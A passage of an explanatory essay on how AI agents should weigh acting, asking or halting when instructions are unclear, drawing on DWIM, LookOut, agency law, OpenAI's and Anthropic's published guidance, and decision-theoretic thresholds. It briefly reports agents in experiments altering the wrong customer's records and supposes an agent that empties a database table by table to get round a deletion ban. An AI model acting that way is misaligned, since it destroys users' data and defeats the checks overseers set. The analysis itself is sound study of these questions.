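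Yang and colleagues found signs of such hidden dependence when they ran the same prompts on successive versions of two model families. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for text that readers could skim, one update of OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model 48% less likely to produce it. A developer who hadn't written this requirement down would have had little reason to test for it.

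It is harder to establish whether people specify less because a model fills the gaps for them. Yang and colleagues believe that developers expect the model to use common sense, and so start with a short prompt and add instructions when something goes wrong. They base this on earlier studies of how people write prompts, and their own experiments didn't test whether this expectation causes developers to specify less.

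In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture by describing it to an image generator. Each person had at least ten attempts, and the best fifth of participants earned a bonus. People who used the newer generator, DALL-E 3, wrote prompts 24% longer than people who used DALL-E 2, and the difference grew with each attempt. DALL-E 3 made better use of detailed descriptions, which gave people a reason to write them.

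The experiment's conditions favoured careful prompts. Participants saw every result beside the target, earned more for accuracy and finished within 25 minutes. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a server has no target to compare the result with, and may learn of a wrong guess weeks later or never. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how carefully people write prompts after their agent has guessed correctly for a year. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same users for months and compare those whose agents fill gaps silently with those whose agents point out the gaps.

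The experiment does give direct evidence about silent interpretation. A third group used DALL-E 3 with its normal settings, where another model, GPT-4, rewrote each prompt without the participants' knowledge. Rewriting erased 58% of the improvement that DALL-E 3 had brought over DALL-E 2. GPT-4 often added details or slightly changed the meaning, which may make a picture more attractive but makes it harder to copy an existing one. Since the participants never saw the rewritten prompts, the experiment can't show how much better they would have done if they had been able to correct them.

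### Announcing the guess and keeping it reversible

Supporters of best effort can accept much of this criticism, because most of it is about guessing without telling the user. An agent can put one line at the top of the sales report: "I took 'last quarter' to mean August to October." The user then learns which words were unclear and can word the next request better, or tell the agent once which calendar the company uses. Thomson and Schinazi acknowledge that flexibility can help when people write the input, particularly people who aren't experts. They also think programs with a human operator are well suited to exposing errors. With an agent, unlike on a large network, the person who reads the assumption usually wrote the request.

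The announcement works only if the user reads it. DWIM could report each correction in a line because it usually changed one word at a time, but an agent may make forty choices in an hour, and listing them all would make the important one hard to find. The agent should list the doubtful choices first and leave out those that nobody would dispute, such as the currency.

To keep a guess reversible, the agent often has to choose a different action, such as saving a new file beside the old one, drafting an email without sending it, or renaming a database instead of deleting it. It also has to consider what happens before the user can correct the guess. If the nightly tests fail because the agent renamed the database they use, restoring the name won't recover the lost night of testing. If the agent renames a database on Friday evening and deletes it on Sunday, a user who is away for the weekend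 can't object in time. Later work can also make a guess harder to reverse. An agent that draws thirty charts for the wrong quarter has to redraw them all, so it should show the user the first one if the user is available.

DWIM included a precaution of this kind. After some repairs it had to run part of a program a second time, which is harmless if that part computes a sum but not if it adds a record to a file. It did so without asking only if every function involved was on a list of those safe to repeat. Otherwise it asked the user, but if the user didn't answer, it went ahead anyway. An agent could do better by making the default depend on the action. When nobody replies, it could finish the draft but not send it, and rename the database but not delete it.

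The case for carrying on therefore depends on conditions that the sales report largely meets and the staging request does not.

| Condition | Sales report overnight | Deleting the old staging database |
|---|---|---|
| One reading is clearly the most plausible | Partly: earlier reports may show which quarter the company uses | No, if all three databases are idle |
| The user learns of the guess before it does harm | Yes, from the first line of the report | No: the deletion takes effect at once |
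| Somebody can reverse the guess cheaply | Yes, in ten minutes | Not without a backup |
| Waiting for an answer costs more than correcting a mistake | Yes, if the user needs the report in the morning | No: an idle database costs only disk space |

An agent doesn't have to meet every condition equally well. If it can't tell which quarter the user meant, it can still pick one, or write both reports, because a mistake is easy to correct. Announcing a guess wouldn't make up for deleting the wrong database. In experiments, agents often guess even when the conditions don't hold, as when they changed the wrong customer's records.

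When the user is asleep at 11 p.m., the agent has more reason to carry on because nobody can answer a question, but carrying on is also riskier because nobody will read an announcement or reverse a mistake. The agent can write the sales report overnight, but it should leave any deletion until the user is awake.

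## The case for asking first

When an agent has searched the server and still cannot tell which staging database to delete, the person who gave the instruction usually knows. If the agent guesses, it may destroy the wrong data, and if it halts, the user has to write a new request. Answering a question takes the user a few seconds and lets the agent delete the right database. People who favour asking first don't mind if the agent looks around beforehand or carries on where the answer is obvious, but they object when it makes a choice for the user that the user could have told it.

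A more capable model would still need to ask. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation or what the user will do with the result. If the only record of the audit that requires `staging_2023` is an email the agent cannot open, the agent cannot discover the audit by reasoning about the server's logs.

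Halting with a good explanation is close to asking a question, since the user learns what is missing either way. But a question keeps the task open, so a one-word answer can restart it if the question is worded well. If the agent only writes "Please clarify", the user has to work out what was unclear. The agent could write that three databases fit the instruction, that `staging_old` has had no connections since March, `staging_2023` since April and `staging_2024` since May, and ask which one to delete. The user can answer that quickly, and might also notice that none of the three should be deleted.

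### Horvitz's rule for interrupting people

In the 1990s, software designers disagreed about whether programs should act on users' behalf or just give them better controls. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, proposed that the user and the program share the initiative. It listed twelve principles for doing so, three of which apply directly to unclear instructions. When the user's goal is unclear, the program should be able to ask, but should take into account how much a needless question would bother the user. It should limit the harm of its poor guesses, for example by giving up when nobody responds and by being easy to dismiss. Under uncertainty, "doing less" is preferable, as long as the program does it correctly.

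Horvitz tried out the principles in LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's email and calendar software. When a user opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user would want to schedule something because of it. Horvitz's team had trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was in the middle range, LookOut asked the user. If it was high, the program opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to check.

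LookOut asked in the middle range because an unwanted question annoys people less than an unwanted appointment form, but asking about something the user plainly wants wastes a moment. Users could set the range's two boundaries themselves, or tell LookOut how much they valued each outcome and let it calculate the boundaries. The boundaries also moved with circumstances. LookOut needed to be surer before it acted when the user was concentrating on something else, because an interruption does more harm then.

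If an email named no exact time, LookOut showed the user the most relevant day, week or month and let them do the rest. An agent can similarly do less by renaming a database instead of deleting it.

When nobody answered its question, LookOut waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared without creating an appointment. It waited longer if it calculated that the user probably wanted help, or if the microphone picked up a "hmmm". Interlisp's DWIM, by contrast, treated silence as a yes for most spelling corrections. LookOut's default of doing nothing is clearly better for an agent that is about to delete something.

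Timing mattered too. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they turned to the calendar, and found that they spent longer on longer messages, up to a point. LookOut therefore waited to make its offer until the user had probably finished reading.

LookOut had an easier job than a modern agent. At worst, it opened an unwanted window, and it only had to decide whether the user wanted one known service, whereas a modern agent has to identify the possible readings of an instruction before it can ask about them. Horvitz reported no comparison of LookOut with and without its questions, so the paper offers a carefully reasoned design but no evidence that asking left users better off.

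### What the law expects of a human agent

People acted on others' unclear instructions long before software did, and English courts have had to decide who bears the loss when an agent picks the wrong reading.

In *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), a Liverpool merchant ordered 500 tons of sugar from commission agents in Mauritius, adding that fifty tons more or less did not matter if it helped them find a suitable ship. The agents bought about 400 tons at his price, sent it in one ship and meant to send the rest in another. The merchant refused the cargo because he had meant a single shipment of roughly the full amount. The House of Lords found for the agents. Lord Chelmsford held that if an order has two possible meanings and the agent acts on one of them in good faith, the principal cannot disown the act by saying he meant the other.

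The earlier rule, which seems to give agents broad permission to guess, came from a case in which a letter from Mauritius took weeks to reach Liverpool and the price of sugar could change before an answer arrived. In *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), a dispute about a letter of credit, Lord Justice Robert Goff limited that rule. He said that anyone who relies on their own reading of a document must have acted reasonably in all the circumstances. If the document is obviously ambiguous, it may well be right for the agent to ask for clarification before acting, if there is time, especially now that modern communications make asking easy.

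So a human agent's duty to ask depends on whether the ambiguity is evident, whether the principal is within reach and whether the matter can wait. An AI agent told to "delete the old staging database" can see the ambiguity once it lists the databases and finds more than one that fits. If the user is online and the databases are idle, all three conditions favour asking. Guessing which quarter an overnight sales report should cover is more defensible if the user is away and the report is due before they return.

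The comparison is limited because these cases settle who pays after something has gone wrong, not which action was best beforehand. The merchant in Liverpool could resell his sugar, but a court judgment can't restore a deleted database. A commission agent also has a good reason to write a letter first, since he may have to pay for an unreasonable guess. An AI agent has no money to lose, so its developer has to give it a reason to ask.

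### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI does this partly through the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for agents in September 2025, covering the scope of what an agent may do and the side effects of its actions. The latest version dates from 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged it similar to the previous version in philosophy and in practice.

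The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI (2025) illustrates the risk of misunderstanding with a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should identify which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate.

Under a separate OpenAI guideline, the assistant should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of a question. It should first try to fill the gap from context, files or the web, and ask the user only if doubt remains. OpenAI warns that trivial questions waste people's time, and prefers that the assistant state an assumption the user can correct. Unless a mistake would do too much harm or the task is too unclear, the assistant should make an attempt and mention what would help it do better. Where it can, it should start on preliminary work while it waits for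 an answer.

The guideline comes with examples:

- A user asks about popular colleges in Rochester. The assistant should assume Rochester, New York, and offer to look at another Rochester if the user meant one.
- A user asks who is on the roster of the Giants. The assistant should ask which of three teams the user means, unless it remembers that this user follows the one in San Francisco.
- A user wants help with a Valentine's card for a husband. The assistant should ask about tone and shared memories, because a generic card would be of little use.
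- A developer asks for a piece of Python code in JavaScript and wants nothing but code in reply. The assistant should not ask where the code will run. It should pick the likeliest environment and name it in a comment inside the code.

OpenAI doesn't explain why a model should guess which Rochester a user means but ask which Giants, even though a wrong guess takes the user one more message to correct in either case. Presumably one Rochester is much more likely than the other, while "the Giants" could reasonably mean any of several teams, but a model has to infer this. Mowshowitz similarly complains that in many of the examples OpenAI added in 2026, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples help little with hard cases.

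OpenAI is stricter about agents. It says that when a user's goals are unclear, an agent should be cautious and minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. The agent should take "extra care" with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and consider making a backup or doing a trial run first. If the user may have left out a "not", or has given contradictory details, such as asking for a Friday flight while keeping a Saturday departure, the agent should lean towards asking before it does anything that could have serious consequences.

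In one example of this caution, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from newsletters "I don't read" and to delete old promotional emails. The assistant should offer to show a list of the newsletters first, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. But the user explicitly asked for deletion, and under the guideline on asking, an assistant doesn't need approval for a step that the request logically requires. In the 2025 version, the caution about side effects had the highest authority and the guideline had the lowest, so the caution took precedence.

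In the 2026 version, Mowshowitz reports, OpenAI lowered control of side effects to a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. He regretted the change, although when he asked an AI model, the answer was that it made no practical difference. The guidance still includes asking for clarification. The new text also warns against models privately deciding what somebody "really" wants. A model may predict what the user would choose after some thought, but it should not treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made. This is perhaps the best argument in either version for asking, because it applies even when the prediction is right.

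Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should do nothing if two root-level rules conflict. These are the spec's highest rules, which users and developers cannot override. An unclear request rarely raises such a conflict, so the rule does not support halting whenever instructions are unclear.

The guidance on text that an agent comes across while working, such as an instructions file in a software project, combines all the options. The agent should ignore instructions unrelated to the task and follow low-risk ones that the user clearly intended. It should ask about any that the user might have intended but that could do serious damage. Otherwise, it should act on its best guess and "loudly" point out the assumption at the end.

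### What Anthropic tells Claude

Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for the Claude models, published in January 2026. Under the constitution, Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally", and consider the goals behind it and any standards the user didn't think to mention.

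Anthropic observes that on long tasks, an agent can lose a lot of time by stopping for human input. Claude should therefore try to avoid the delay, such as by finding a way to ask someone a question or by making its choices clear and reversible, and keep working productively in the meantime. It should be especially careful with destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further when an agent works on its own. Anthropic thinks a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action.

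Asking at this point helps with the staging request because the agent has already searched, so it can ask about a specific database and report what it found. But the user may have gone home by then.

Under the constitution, Claude should also look for the best overall reading of unclear instructions from operators, the businesses that build products on Claude. It should generally raise the problem with the product's user only if it has good evidence that the operator meant the user to see the instructions. If one of an operator's instructions is permissive and another cautious, Claude should follow the cautious one.

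| Situation | OpenAI (October 2025) | Anthropic (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A gap that matters little | Assume, say so and invite correction | Find the most plausible reading |
| A step that is hard to reverse | Confirm first, or choose a reversible step | Pause just before the step |
| A long task with nobody watching | Stay within limits agreed beforehand, and stop when the agreed time runs out | Keep working on what doesn't depend on the answer; wind down if nobody seems to know the work is still running |
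| The fixed rules at the top | If two conflict, do nothing | Refusing always satisfies them, but is not automatically safe in other ways |

The two companies would handle the staging databases in much the same way. They differ more over how an agent should work unattended. OpenAI wants the agent and the user to agree on limits in advance, and the agent must ask for approval before exceeding them, even if doing so would seem to serve the user. Anthropic relies more on Claude to recognise when a pause is worthwhile.

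Both companies leave the hardest part to the model's judgment. Neither gives a figure for how likely a reading has to be or how much damage is too much, whereas LookOut's users could set both boundaries as numbers. OpenAI did this deliberately. In its account of the Model Spec, it describes the guidance on side effects as a list of considerations for the model to balance against finishing the job quickly, and doubts that a single mechanical rule would do. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* goes further and calls for models to use good judgment where their instructions don't explicitly cover a situation. This is reasonable, but it makes the guidance hard to test, because two agents could treat the same request differently and both claim to have followed it.

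These documents also describe how the companies want their models to behave, which may differ from how they actually behave. OpenAI says it usually aims up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour, and that training can unintentionally teach them something else.

### When nobody is there to answer

If an agent asks a question while the user is asleep, the work stops, as it would if the agent had halted. Asking earlier partly solves this. OpenAI describes a user who tells an assistant to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant lists its plan: non-stop flights, three nights in a hotel near Canary Wharf, a total of no more than $4,000, and everything finished within 24 hours. The user can correct any of these in a single reply, and the assistant can then work alone. The user with the sales report could likewise have answered the question about "last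 quarter" before going to bed.

But an agent cannot ask in advance about problems that appear only after it starts work, as in many of Liu and colleagues' tasks. Somebody who favours asking first therefore still needs a rule for what the agent does when nobody answers, and that rule has to involve halting or guessing. It makes sense to use both, so that the agent holds off on the deletion until it gets an answer but goes ahead with the report using its best guess.

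The case for asking assumes that the person who gave the instruction has the missing fact, so it is much weaker when the agent cannot reach that person. In some settings, nobody will read the question. The developer who asked for JavaScript may have written a program that runs whatever the agent returns, and a question about the environment would crash it. In other settings, the agent can only ask someone who does not have the answer. A customer chatting with an airline's assistant did not write the airline's instructions and does not know what the airline meant by them.

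### When the user doesn't know either

The user may have inherited the staging server last month and copied the phrase "the old staging database" from a colleague's to-do list. If the agent asks them to choose among three names, they might pick the one that sounds oldest. The agent would then have permission to delete a database based on the user's guess instead of its own. This may be worse in one respect than the agent guessing silently, because everyone will later believe that someone had checked.

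The agent can reduce this risk by asking why the user wants the databases deleted. The user probably knows that, even if they don't recognise the names. If the aim is to free disk space, the agent can report the size of each database. If it is to stop paying for unused databases, the dates of the last connections matter more. The agent can also warn that the deletion is permanent, which gives an unsure user a reason to say so. "I don't know" is a useful answer, because the agent then knows to leave the databases alone and suggest asking the colleague who wrote the list.

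Users are sometimes mistaken about the facts. A user who wrongly believes that `staging_2023` is empty will readily confirm its deletion. The agent should therefore include what it has found in its question, particularly anything that contradicts what the user said.

### When a question hands the work back

People give work to an agent so that they don't have to do it themselves. An agent that asked which database was out of use, when it could have found out from the logs, would be handing that work back to the user. OpenAI also worries that users who have to confirm every trivial step will get used to approving everything, so their approval will no longer protect anyone.

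The usual reply is that the agent should look for the answer before asking, and both companies' guidance is compatible with that. OpenAI has added past conversations and stored memories to the places to look. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how these should inform the model's view of what a person intends. An agent that remembers how a user named databases last year may not need to ask, but it may be wrong if the user has since changed teams. Mowshowitz notes that in the new text OpenAI warns models against drawing too much from such history.

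Looking first can't answer every question, because some depend on preferences the user hasn't formed yet, as with the Valentine's card. OpenAI counts it as a mistake to write a generic card without asking, but many people find it easier to say what is wrong with a draft than to describe what they want. A draft and two questions in the same message would serve both them and users who can describe what they want, and a bad draft does little harm. The agent with the staging databases can't offer a deletion as a draft, so it has to ask before it acts.

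## When acting, asking and halting each cost least

The arguments for halting, carrying on and asking all depend on the harm each choice can do, such as a lost database, a missing report or an interrupted user. Four numbers let us compare these harms. Let p be the probability that the agent's most plausible reading is right, L the loss if it acts on that reading and is wrong, c the loss from asking a question whose answer settles the matter, and d the loss from halting. The losses below are illustrative and measured in minutes of people's time.

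Acting on the right reading costs nothing, so acting costs (1 − p)L on average. Asking costs c and halting costs d, whichever reading is right. Acting is therefore cheapest when (1 − p)L is no more than the smaller of c and d:

act when p ≥ 1 − min(c, d) ÷ L

The right-hand side is the halting threshold. Below it, the agent should ask if c is smaller than d, and halt otherwise.

Suppose the user with three staging databases is at the keyboard. Answering a question takes the user 1 minute, while halting takes 10, because the user has to read the agent's explanation and write a new request. If the agent only renames a database, a mistake takes about 5 minutes to fix and the threshold is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. If it deletes a database that has no backup, rebuilding the data might take 10,000 minutes, about a month of one person's work, and the threshold is 0.9999. An agent that is 90% sure should rename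 the database without asking, but ask before deleting one.

### Chow's reject rule

The rule comes from pattern recognition. A machine that sorts post by reading handwritten postcodes can set unclear envelopes aside for a person, and the more it sets aside, the fewer it misdirects. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived the rule that gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a rejection is 0.2 times as bad as an error. The machine should then accept an answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. It doesn't need to distinguish 88% from 96%, since both lead to the same decision.

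An agent can often manage with rough numbers, because precise figures matter only near the threshold. If it is 60% sure which database the user meant, its best choice is the same whether rebuilding the wrong one would take 5,000 minutes or 20,000.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, adds the condition that a rejection must do less harm than an error. Otherwise the machine should decide every time. The overnight sales report fails this condition because correcting a report on the wrong quarter takes ten minutes, whereas the user might lose two hours if the report is missing. The agent should therefore write the report however unsure it is.

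DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derived the same threshold for language-model agents that either act on a prediction or pass the decision to a person. They proved that if the agent's probabilities are accurate, the only threshold that minimises the expected cost is 1 − (cost of passing the decision on ÷ cost of an error). Their formula has no d because their agents cannot halt.

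The rule treats every mistake as equally bad, which isn't true in some real cases. Suppose the agent is 60% sure that the user meant `staging_2023`, which has no backup, and 40% sure that the user meant `staging_2024`, which somebody could restore in an hour. Deleting `staging_2023` would lose an average of 0.4 × 10,000 = 4,000 minutes, and deleting `staging_2024` would lose an average of 0.6 × 60 = 36 minutes. Acting on the less likely reading would therefore lose much less time on average, but asking the user would take only one minute.

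### What a question is worth

An agent could ask about almost anything, so it needs a way to tell which questions are worth the interruption. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, provided one in a 1966 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He argued that probabilities alone cannot show how much an uncertainty matters. By the standard measure of information, having whale steak for supper and losing everything on the stock market are equally informative if they are equally likely. Howard instead measured information by how much it improves a decision.

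His example is a company bidding for a contract. It believes that its own cost lies between 0 and 1 and its rivals' lowest bid between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who reveals one of the two unknowns. Learning its own cost would raise the company's expected profit by 1/96, while learning the rival bid would raise it by 27/96, although the range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide. Knowing the rival bid lets the company decide whether to win the contract, while knowing its own cost only helps it avoid contracts that would lose money. No study of its costs can tell the company more than the clairvoyant would, so it should never pay more than 1/96 for one.

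For an agent, the clairvoyant is a user who knows the answer. The answer is worth (1 − p)L, the average loss it prevents, if the agent would otherwise act, and d if the agent would otherwise halt. If no possible answer would change what the agent does, the question is worth nothing. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of agents that help people make plans, values missing facts this way, using a solver to calculate how much worse the plan could turn out if a fact stayed unknown. As controls, it includes hidden facts that leave the plan unchanged.

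Some researchers instead value a question by how much uncertainty it removes. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask questions by rewarding it when an answer raised the probability it assigned to the user's true goal. Two answers that raise that probability by the same amount earn the same reward, even if one prevents a spelling mistake and the other prevents the loss of a database.

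Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, compared the two approaches on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. When the agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini and its first answer was final, the methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the one that calculated the value of each question, but were only about as accurate.

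When an agent should stop asking also depends on the stakes and on the penalty for each question. In Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Value of Information*, agents asked questions before naming either an animal, for a reward of 1, or a disease, for a reward of 10, with the same penalty per question. An agent that calculated the value of each question kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a fixed confidence threshold would have stopped it. In one set of tests, the best fixed threshold was 0.9 when the penalty was 0.01, but 0.5 when it was 0.10. At a penalty of 0.20, an agent that asked nothing scored 0 and beat every other method, including the paper's own, which asked too many questions and scored −0.96.

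### When the answer may not help

Users cannot always answer. Suppose an answer settles the matter only with probability q, and the agent otherwise acts on its best reading anyway. Asking then pays when

c < q(1 − p)L

With p = 0.9 and L = 50, acting loses 5 minutes on average. If the user knows the answer half the time, a one-minute question is worth asking because it saves 2.5 minutes on average. If the user knows only one time in ten, the saving drops to half a minute, which is less than the question takes. An agent that would halt without an answer should ask when c is below qd.

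The same calculation shows why an agent should usually search for an answer before it asks. With p = 0.9 and L = 5, acting loses half a minute on average, so a one-minute question isn't worthwhile. A six-second search of the logs that settles the matter half the time is worthwhile, because it takes 0.1 minutes and saves an average of 0.25. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) gives a similar rule for models that answer factual questions. The model should search if its accuracy after searching, discounted for the delay, is at least as high as its accuracy without searching.

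A wrong answer from the user is worse than no answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studied a small model that can hand its task to a stronger model, which is right with probability q. Once the small model has finished its own work, it should hand over only if its own chance of being right, p, is below q − c/L. Suppose asking takes 1 minute (c), a wrong action loses 50 minutes (L), and the agent is 95% sure. Acting then loses 2.5 minutes on average. If the user says "I don't know" one time in ten and is otherwise right, asking loses only 1.25 minutes. But if the user names the wrong database one time in ten and the agent obeys, asking loses 6. A user who has just inherited the server could easily be wrong that often, so the agent should check the answer against the logs before acting.

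Doctors make a similar choice between treating a patient, testing and doing nothing. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a model from 1980 in which the doctor does nothing if the disease is unlikely enough, treats without a test if it is likely enough, and tests in between. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that both boundaries depend on how accurate the test is. The model fits less well when an agent is unsure which database the user meant, because the loss from halting is d whichever one it was, so a low p is no reason to prefer halting to asking. It fits better when the agent is unsure whether the user wants anything deleted at all, since doing nothing may then be right.

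### Backups, undo and absent users

Developers can often lower L more easily than they can raise p. Renaming a database instead of deleting it cuts L from 10,000 to 5. A backup that takes an hour to restore cuts L to 60, which lowers the threshold from 0.9999 to 0.983. But an untested backup gives much less protection than this. If one in twenty turns out to be unusable, L is 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 557, and the threshold is 0.998.

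Questions can be unnecessary when mistakes are easy to correct. In one test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated user correct a wrong answer instead of ending the conversation there. Their method then needed fewer questions and corrections in total than before, while all the methods they compared it with needed more.

c is higher when the user is away. Suppose the user has gone home. Phoning them would take 30 minutes of their evening, and leaving the question open all night would be at least as bad, because the nightly tests can't start while the agent waits. Halting, at 10 minutes, is now better than asking. The threshold for the deletion drops from 0.9999 to 0.999 because the best alternative to acting is worse than it was before.

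In every row of this table, the agent is 60% sure of its reading, so only the costs differ.

| Task | User | L | c | d | Average cost of acting | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a database | At the keyboard | 5 | 1 | 10 | 2 | Ask |
| Rename a database | At home | 5 | 30 | 10 | 2 | Act |
| Delete a database without a backup | At the keyboard | 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 4,000 | Ask |
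| Delete a database without a backup | At home | 10,000 | 30 | 10 | 4,000 | Halt |
| Write the sales report | At home | 10 | 30 | 120 | 4 | Act |

### What overconfidence costs

The rule depends on the true probability, but the agent has only its own estimate. With L = 50 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.98. An agent that reports 0.99 but is right 80% of the time will act and lose an average of 0.2 × 50 = 10 minutes, when asking would have taken 1 minute. It expects to lose only half a minute, so it has no reason to suspect a problem.

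Underconfidence, the opposite mistake, does less harm. An agent that is right 99% of the time but reports a confidence of 0.80 will ask, which takes 1 minute, when acting would have lost half a minute on average. On each decision, underconfidence wastes at most the time one question takes, whereas overconfidence can lose almost all of L.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that systematic overconfidence and systematic underconfidence both raise the expected cost, and they found overconfidence more often in the models they tested. A developer can cancel a constant bias by moving the threshold. For example, an agent that always overstates its chances by one percentage point needs a threshold one point higher.

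A bias that varies from task to task is harder to correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are wrong. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, which did better on remote-sensing images. A developer could similarly set one threshold for deleting data and another for sending email. Shaikh proved that the extra loss from a bad decision to hand over has a limit that depends on calibration, and concludes that better calibration matters more than a cleverer rule.

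### Many small assumptions

A long task can involve dozens of assumptions. If an agent makes twenty independent ones, each 95% likely to be right, the probability that all are right is about 36% (0.95^20). To be 95% sure that all twenty are right, the agent would have to be about 99.7% sure of each.

How much this matters depends on how the mistakes combine. If each wrong assumption spoils one chart that takes 20 minutes to redraw, the agent can expect to make one mistake and lose 20 minutes, the same time it would take to ask twenty questions. But if any wrong assumption ruins the whole 200-minute job, acting on all twenty loses an average of 0.64 × 200 = 128 minutes. An agent that considers each assumption separately may count only the chart in L, and so use a threshold of 0.95 when it needs at least 0.995.

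An agent can also save time by putting its questions in one message, and the answers may be worth more together than separately. In Howard's bidding example, learning both its own cost and the rival bid is worth 29/96 to the company, slightly more than the 28/96 total for learning each alone.

The 36% figure holds only if the assumptions are independent. If all twenty follow from one guess about which financial calendar the company uses, they will be right or wrong together. The probability that all are right is then still 95%, and the agent can check them all with one question.

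### When a fixed ban beats an estimate

As L grows, the threshold approaches 1, and eventually nobody can tell whether an agent meets it. The threshold of 0.9999 for the deletion without a backup allows one mistake in 10,000, so an agent that has never made a mistake may just not have had enough chances to make one.

Drug-safety researchers use the "rule of three" for this problem. If a side effect has not appeared in n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n (*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*). An agent therefore needs about 30,000 cases without an error to support a claim that its error rate is below 1 in 10,000. The exact limit in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives almost the same number. A single error raises the requirement to about 47,000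 cases. A team that made twenty such requests a day would need about four years to reach 30,000, and would probably have replaced the model before then.

Software engineers have the same difficulty with programs that must almost never fail. According to *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), it takes 4.61 million successful tests to support a failure rate of one in a million at 99% confidence. The paper suggests that many small embedded programs could easily complete millions of tests. Testing an agent's reading of instructions is slower, because somebody has to know what the user meant in each case.

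The cases also have to be independent and similar to the ones that matter. Thirty thousand requests with an obvious meaning, for example, are poor evidence of what an agent will do with an unclear reference such as "the old staging database". *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that an assessor who has seen only successes needs other evidence to rule out pessimistic explanations for them. Without it, more successes may never make the assessor confident enough.

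A fixed ban, such as a harness rule that blocks every deletion until the user types the database's name, avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on p. Suppose the agent has made 1,000 deletions without a mistake. By the rule of three, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, and at that rate the user would lose an average of 30 minutes per deletion. The ban takes 1 minute per deletion, which is wasted if the agent never makes mistakes but saves almost half an hour on average if its error rate is near the limit.

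Bans suit irreversible actions that can wait, but a ban that stopped an agent halfway through moving customer records could do more damage than it prevented. A ban on one command also leaves others open, so an agent that is banned from deleting a database might empty it table by table. If users are asked to confirm fifty deletions a week, they may stop reading the names of what they are deleting. It is safer to make a person run the command when nobody could rebuild the data.

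### Where the three views part

People who favour halting, carrying on or asking can all accept this rule, because they mostly disagree about the values to put in it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle for access to files assumes that L is large and d is small, and an access rule has no means of checking what someone meant. For Teitelman's DWIM, p was high because it corrected only errors with one best match, L was small because the programmer could reverse a correction, and d was large if the user was away. Supporters of asking assume the user is nearby and knows the answer, which makes c small and q close to 1.

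The rule can't supply these numbers for a real agent. Experiments have to establish whether an agent can accurately estimate how likely it is to have understood an instruction, whether it becomes more careful as L rises, and what c and q are when it questions real people.

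## Do agents notice when an instruction is unclear?

An agent can use the halting threshold only if it has a reasonably accurate estimate of p, the probability that it has read the instruction correctly. Researchers have often measured agents' confidence, but mostly their confidence that they can do a task, which is different from confidence that they have understood which task the user means.

An agent asked to fix a difficult bug from a detailed report may know exactly what the user wants and still fail. An agent told to "delete the old staging database" only has to run one short command, so if it fails, it has almost certainly chosen the wrong database. Let p be the probability that the agent interprets the instruction correctly, and s the probability that it then does the job properly. Ignoring cases where a wrong interpretation happens to produce the right result, the user gets what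 they wanted with probability p × s. This might be 0.98 × 0.30 = 0.29 for the bug and 0.60 × 0.99 = 0.59 for the database. An agent that forecasts its own success is estimating this product, and when the instructions are clear, nearly all the error in its forecast comes from misjudging s.

A study of overconfidence can therefore provide evidence about p only if some of its instructions are unclear and its tests count a misreading as a failure. The researchers also have to separate failures of understanding from failures of skill, which the studies of coding agents below don't do. Overconfidence and failure to notice unclear instructions may still have a common cause, because an agent that doesn't look for flaws in its own work may not look for a second reading of the request either. That needs to be tested directly.

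### How well agents predict their own success

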